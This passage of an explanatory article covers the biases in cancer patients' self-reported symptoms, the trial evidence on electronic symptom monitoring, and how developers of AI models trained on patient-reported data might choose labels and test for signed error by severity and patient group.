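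$$\underbrace{5 - 5}_{\text{recorded change}} = \underbrace{(5 - 2)}_{\text{change in fatigue}} + \underbrace{(2 - 5)}_{\text{change in standard}}$$

By her present standard she is three points more tired, although her recorded score has not changed. The method relies on memory, and she may remember her old life as better than it was. Concrete questions, such as how many hours she spent in bed yesterday, are less affected by the problem but don't measure how tired she feels.

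A developer has to decide what the model should predict. The patient's current score of 5 is the right label for a model that estimates what she would say today, but the wrong one for measuring what chemotherapy has done to her, because a model trained on it would learn that chemotherapy had no effect.

### Are patients' own reports biased?

Critics of self-report can point out that people use rating scales differently, that a bad mood can affect answers across a whole questionnaire, and that some patients benefit from overstating or understating what they feel.

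*Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Karsten, Gebert and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that patients may answer differently once they know their trial group. The German trial, PRO B, randomly assigned women to weekly symptom monitoring or usual care before they answered their first questionnaire. In that questionnaire, the usual-care group reported more fatigue, at 60.2 compared with 57.5 on a scale where the European average is 50. It also scored worse on most other symptoms, although the two groups were similar in age and disease. Some women may have answered more gloomily because they were disappointed with their group, but the monitoring group also had less time to reply, which may also have contributed to the difference.

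Incentives can lead patients to overstate or understate their symptoms. A patient who wants a stronger painkiller may exaggerate, but the bladder cancer researchers suggest that their patients may have kept quiet about side effects for fear of having to stop treatment. A clinician or model that marked down every report would further underrate symptoms that patients had already understated.

Developers can correct for some of these problems, but not all.

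| Problem | Can a developer correct for it? |
|---|---|
| Patients don't reply, for reasons the record shows | Yes, by giving more weight to similar patients who replied |
| Patients don't reply because of pain the record doesn't show | No, but the developer can calculate a range |
| One question works differently in one group | Yes, by using the other questions |
| One group scores every question higher or lower | Not from the questionnaire alone |
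| One person always picks high or low numbers | Partly, by comparing the person's answers over time |
| A passing mood affects the answers | Mostly, by averaging several days |
| A patient fears losing treatment or hopes to get it | Not for an individual, though keeping answers from the treating doctor may help |

These problems don't make the clinician's rating a better reference, because the clinician usually starts from what the patient says, including the errors, and then guesses how much of it to believe.

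### Does it help patients when clinicians see their answers?

Several randomised trials in cancer care have tested whether it helps to have patients report symptoms online and to alert a nurse or doctor to problems. If patients' reports were mostly noise, clinicians who acted on them would achieve little.

*Remote Oncology Care* summarises the results of the best-known early trial, which took place at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment* (Basch, Schrag and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results of PRO-TECT, which involved 52 American cancer practices. *Real-Time Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Digital Triage and Care-Team Integration* (Deutsch, Volmer and colleagues, 2026) describes ENABLE, a German trial. The table gives the monitored group's result first.

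| Trial | Patients | Symptoms and quality of life | Emergency visits | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering | 766 with advanced tumours | Quality of life improved in 34% and 18% | 34% and 41% of patients | Median of 31.2 and 26.0 months |
| PRO-TECT | 1,191 with metastatic cancer | Median of 15.6 and 12.2 months before quality of life worsened | 1.02 and 1.30 per patient in a year | No difference |
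| PRO B | 909 with metastatic breast cancer | Fatigue 5.4 points lower, quality of life 0.8 points higher | Lower, in the 26% with insurance data | 87.6% and 84.7% alive after a year |
| ENABLE | 487 with early breast cancer | Fatigue 3.9 points lower | Not among its main outcomes | Not among its main outcomes |

Later trials have not reliably reproduced the survival benefit seen in the first trial. In PRO-TECT, the hazard ratio, which compares death rates in the two groups, was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.17). SUPPORT+ also found no difference in survival, according to Oncology News' *Digital symptom monitoring with nurse support helps maintain quality of life*. PRO B's ratio was 0.72, but the analysis was exploratory and the trial lost track of 27% of the usual-care group and 14% of the monitored group. A non-randomised study, *Effectiveness of electronic patient-reported outcomes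 in patients with cancer undergoing immunotherapy*, found a ratio of 0.40, but patients who use such a system may well be healthier to begin with.

The evidence on symptoms is better, though the effects are often modest. In PRO B, the difference in fatigue was well above the 3.3 points that the researchers considered meaningful, but the difference in overall quality of life was well below the 2.9 points they set for that measure. In ENABLE, all the differences were below the trial's stricter threshold of five points. Its comparison group also had the app, advice and regular questionnaires, so the trial measured only the added effect of weekly screening and alerts. An earlier review, *Examining the Effectiveness of Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes in People With Cancer*, found that seven of 14 papers reported better symptoms after about six months.

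Results for hospital use are mixed. In *Remote Symptom Monitoring With Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes in Clinical Cancer Populations*, Rocque, Franks and colleagues compared 1,392 monitored patients in Alabama with 4,557 treated before monitoring began. The monitored patients were 19% less likely to be hospitalized in the first three months and 13% less likely over six months, but just as likely to visit an emergency department. The study excluded patients who never completed a survey, which may have made monitoring look more effective than it was. Among dialysis patients, *Implementation of electronic patient-reported outcome measures in hemodialysis* found better quality of life but no significant change in hospital stays.

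These trials show that patients' answers contain information clinicians can use, but none tested an AI system trained on those answers. When a severe score prompts a nurse to call, the call may prevent an emergency visit. A model trained on such data to predict emergency visits could treat severe symptoms as fairly low risk, which would be dangerous in a hospital where nobody calls. The data should therefore include the alerts and what staff did about them.

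### Guidance for developers

There is no systematic guidance on applying AI to patient-reported data to predict patient outcomes, according to *Using artificial intelligence to predict patient outcomes from patient-reported outcome measures*, a 2025 review. In eye care, *Artificial intelligence and patient reported outcomes in ophthalmology* (Tran, Kandel and colleagues, 2026) found 50 articles that used patient-reported outcomes to develop or evaluate AI. Fourteen were interventional studies, and most of the work came from rich countries.

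Weinfurt and Reeve (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence and the future of patient-centered outcomes* that fixed questions can be ambiguous. They propose a trained AI interviewer that could clarify its questions and what the patient means, which human interviewers cannot do for large numbers of people. This might solve some of the problems with translation and recall periods. But if the AI chooses the score, the result no longer meets the FDA's definition of a patient-reported outcome, because something other than the patient has interpreted the answer. To avoid this, the AI could explain the question and let the patient choose the score.

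### A rule for testing

Developers should report both the model's agreement with clinicians and its average signed error against patients' own scores, with the error broken down by severity level and patient group. This table, calculated from Atkinson's counts for pain, shows why the breakdown by severity matters. The errors are the clinician's grade minus the patient's severity score.

| Patient's severity score | Patients | Clinicians' average signed error |
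|---|---|---|
| 1 (mild) | 210 | −0.47 |
| 2 (moderate) | 183 | −1.10 |
| 3 (severe) | 91 | −1.57 |
| 4 (very severe) | 36 | −2.19 |

The average error over all 525 patients, including five who scored 0, is −0.99, less than half the error for very severe pain. The figures overstate the underrating at the top because the two scales don't match exactly: a clinician's grade 4 means a threat to life. Sorting patients by their own scores also exaggerates how steeply the error grows with those scores, because some patients who chose a 4 happened to choose high that day. Any model with imperfect information will show a similar pattern for this reason. The developer should therefore publish clinicians' errors for the same patients, ideally on the patients' scale, so that readers can see whether the model does better.

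If the model agrees closely with clinicians and has the same negative errors, it probably learned those errors from their ratings. If it agrees less with clinicians but its errors are near zero at every level, the disagreement is a good sign. A difference in error between groups at the same level is a group gap, provided the questions work the same way in both. The developer should also state what share of each group replied, because none of these figures covers the patients who didn't.

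The test needs many patients. If a model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on a 0 to 10 scale, estimating the average error to within half a point takes about 62 patients. Estimating the difference between two groups with the same precision takes about 123 patients in each group, or nearly 1,000 in total if the groups are compared at each of four levels of severity. Very severe pain is uncommon (36 of the 525 patients in Atkinson's data), so developers would have to seek out patients who have it instead of sampling at random.
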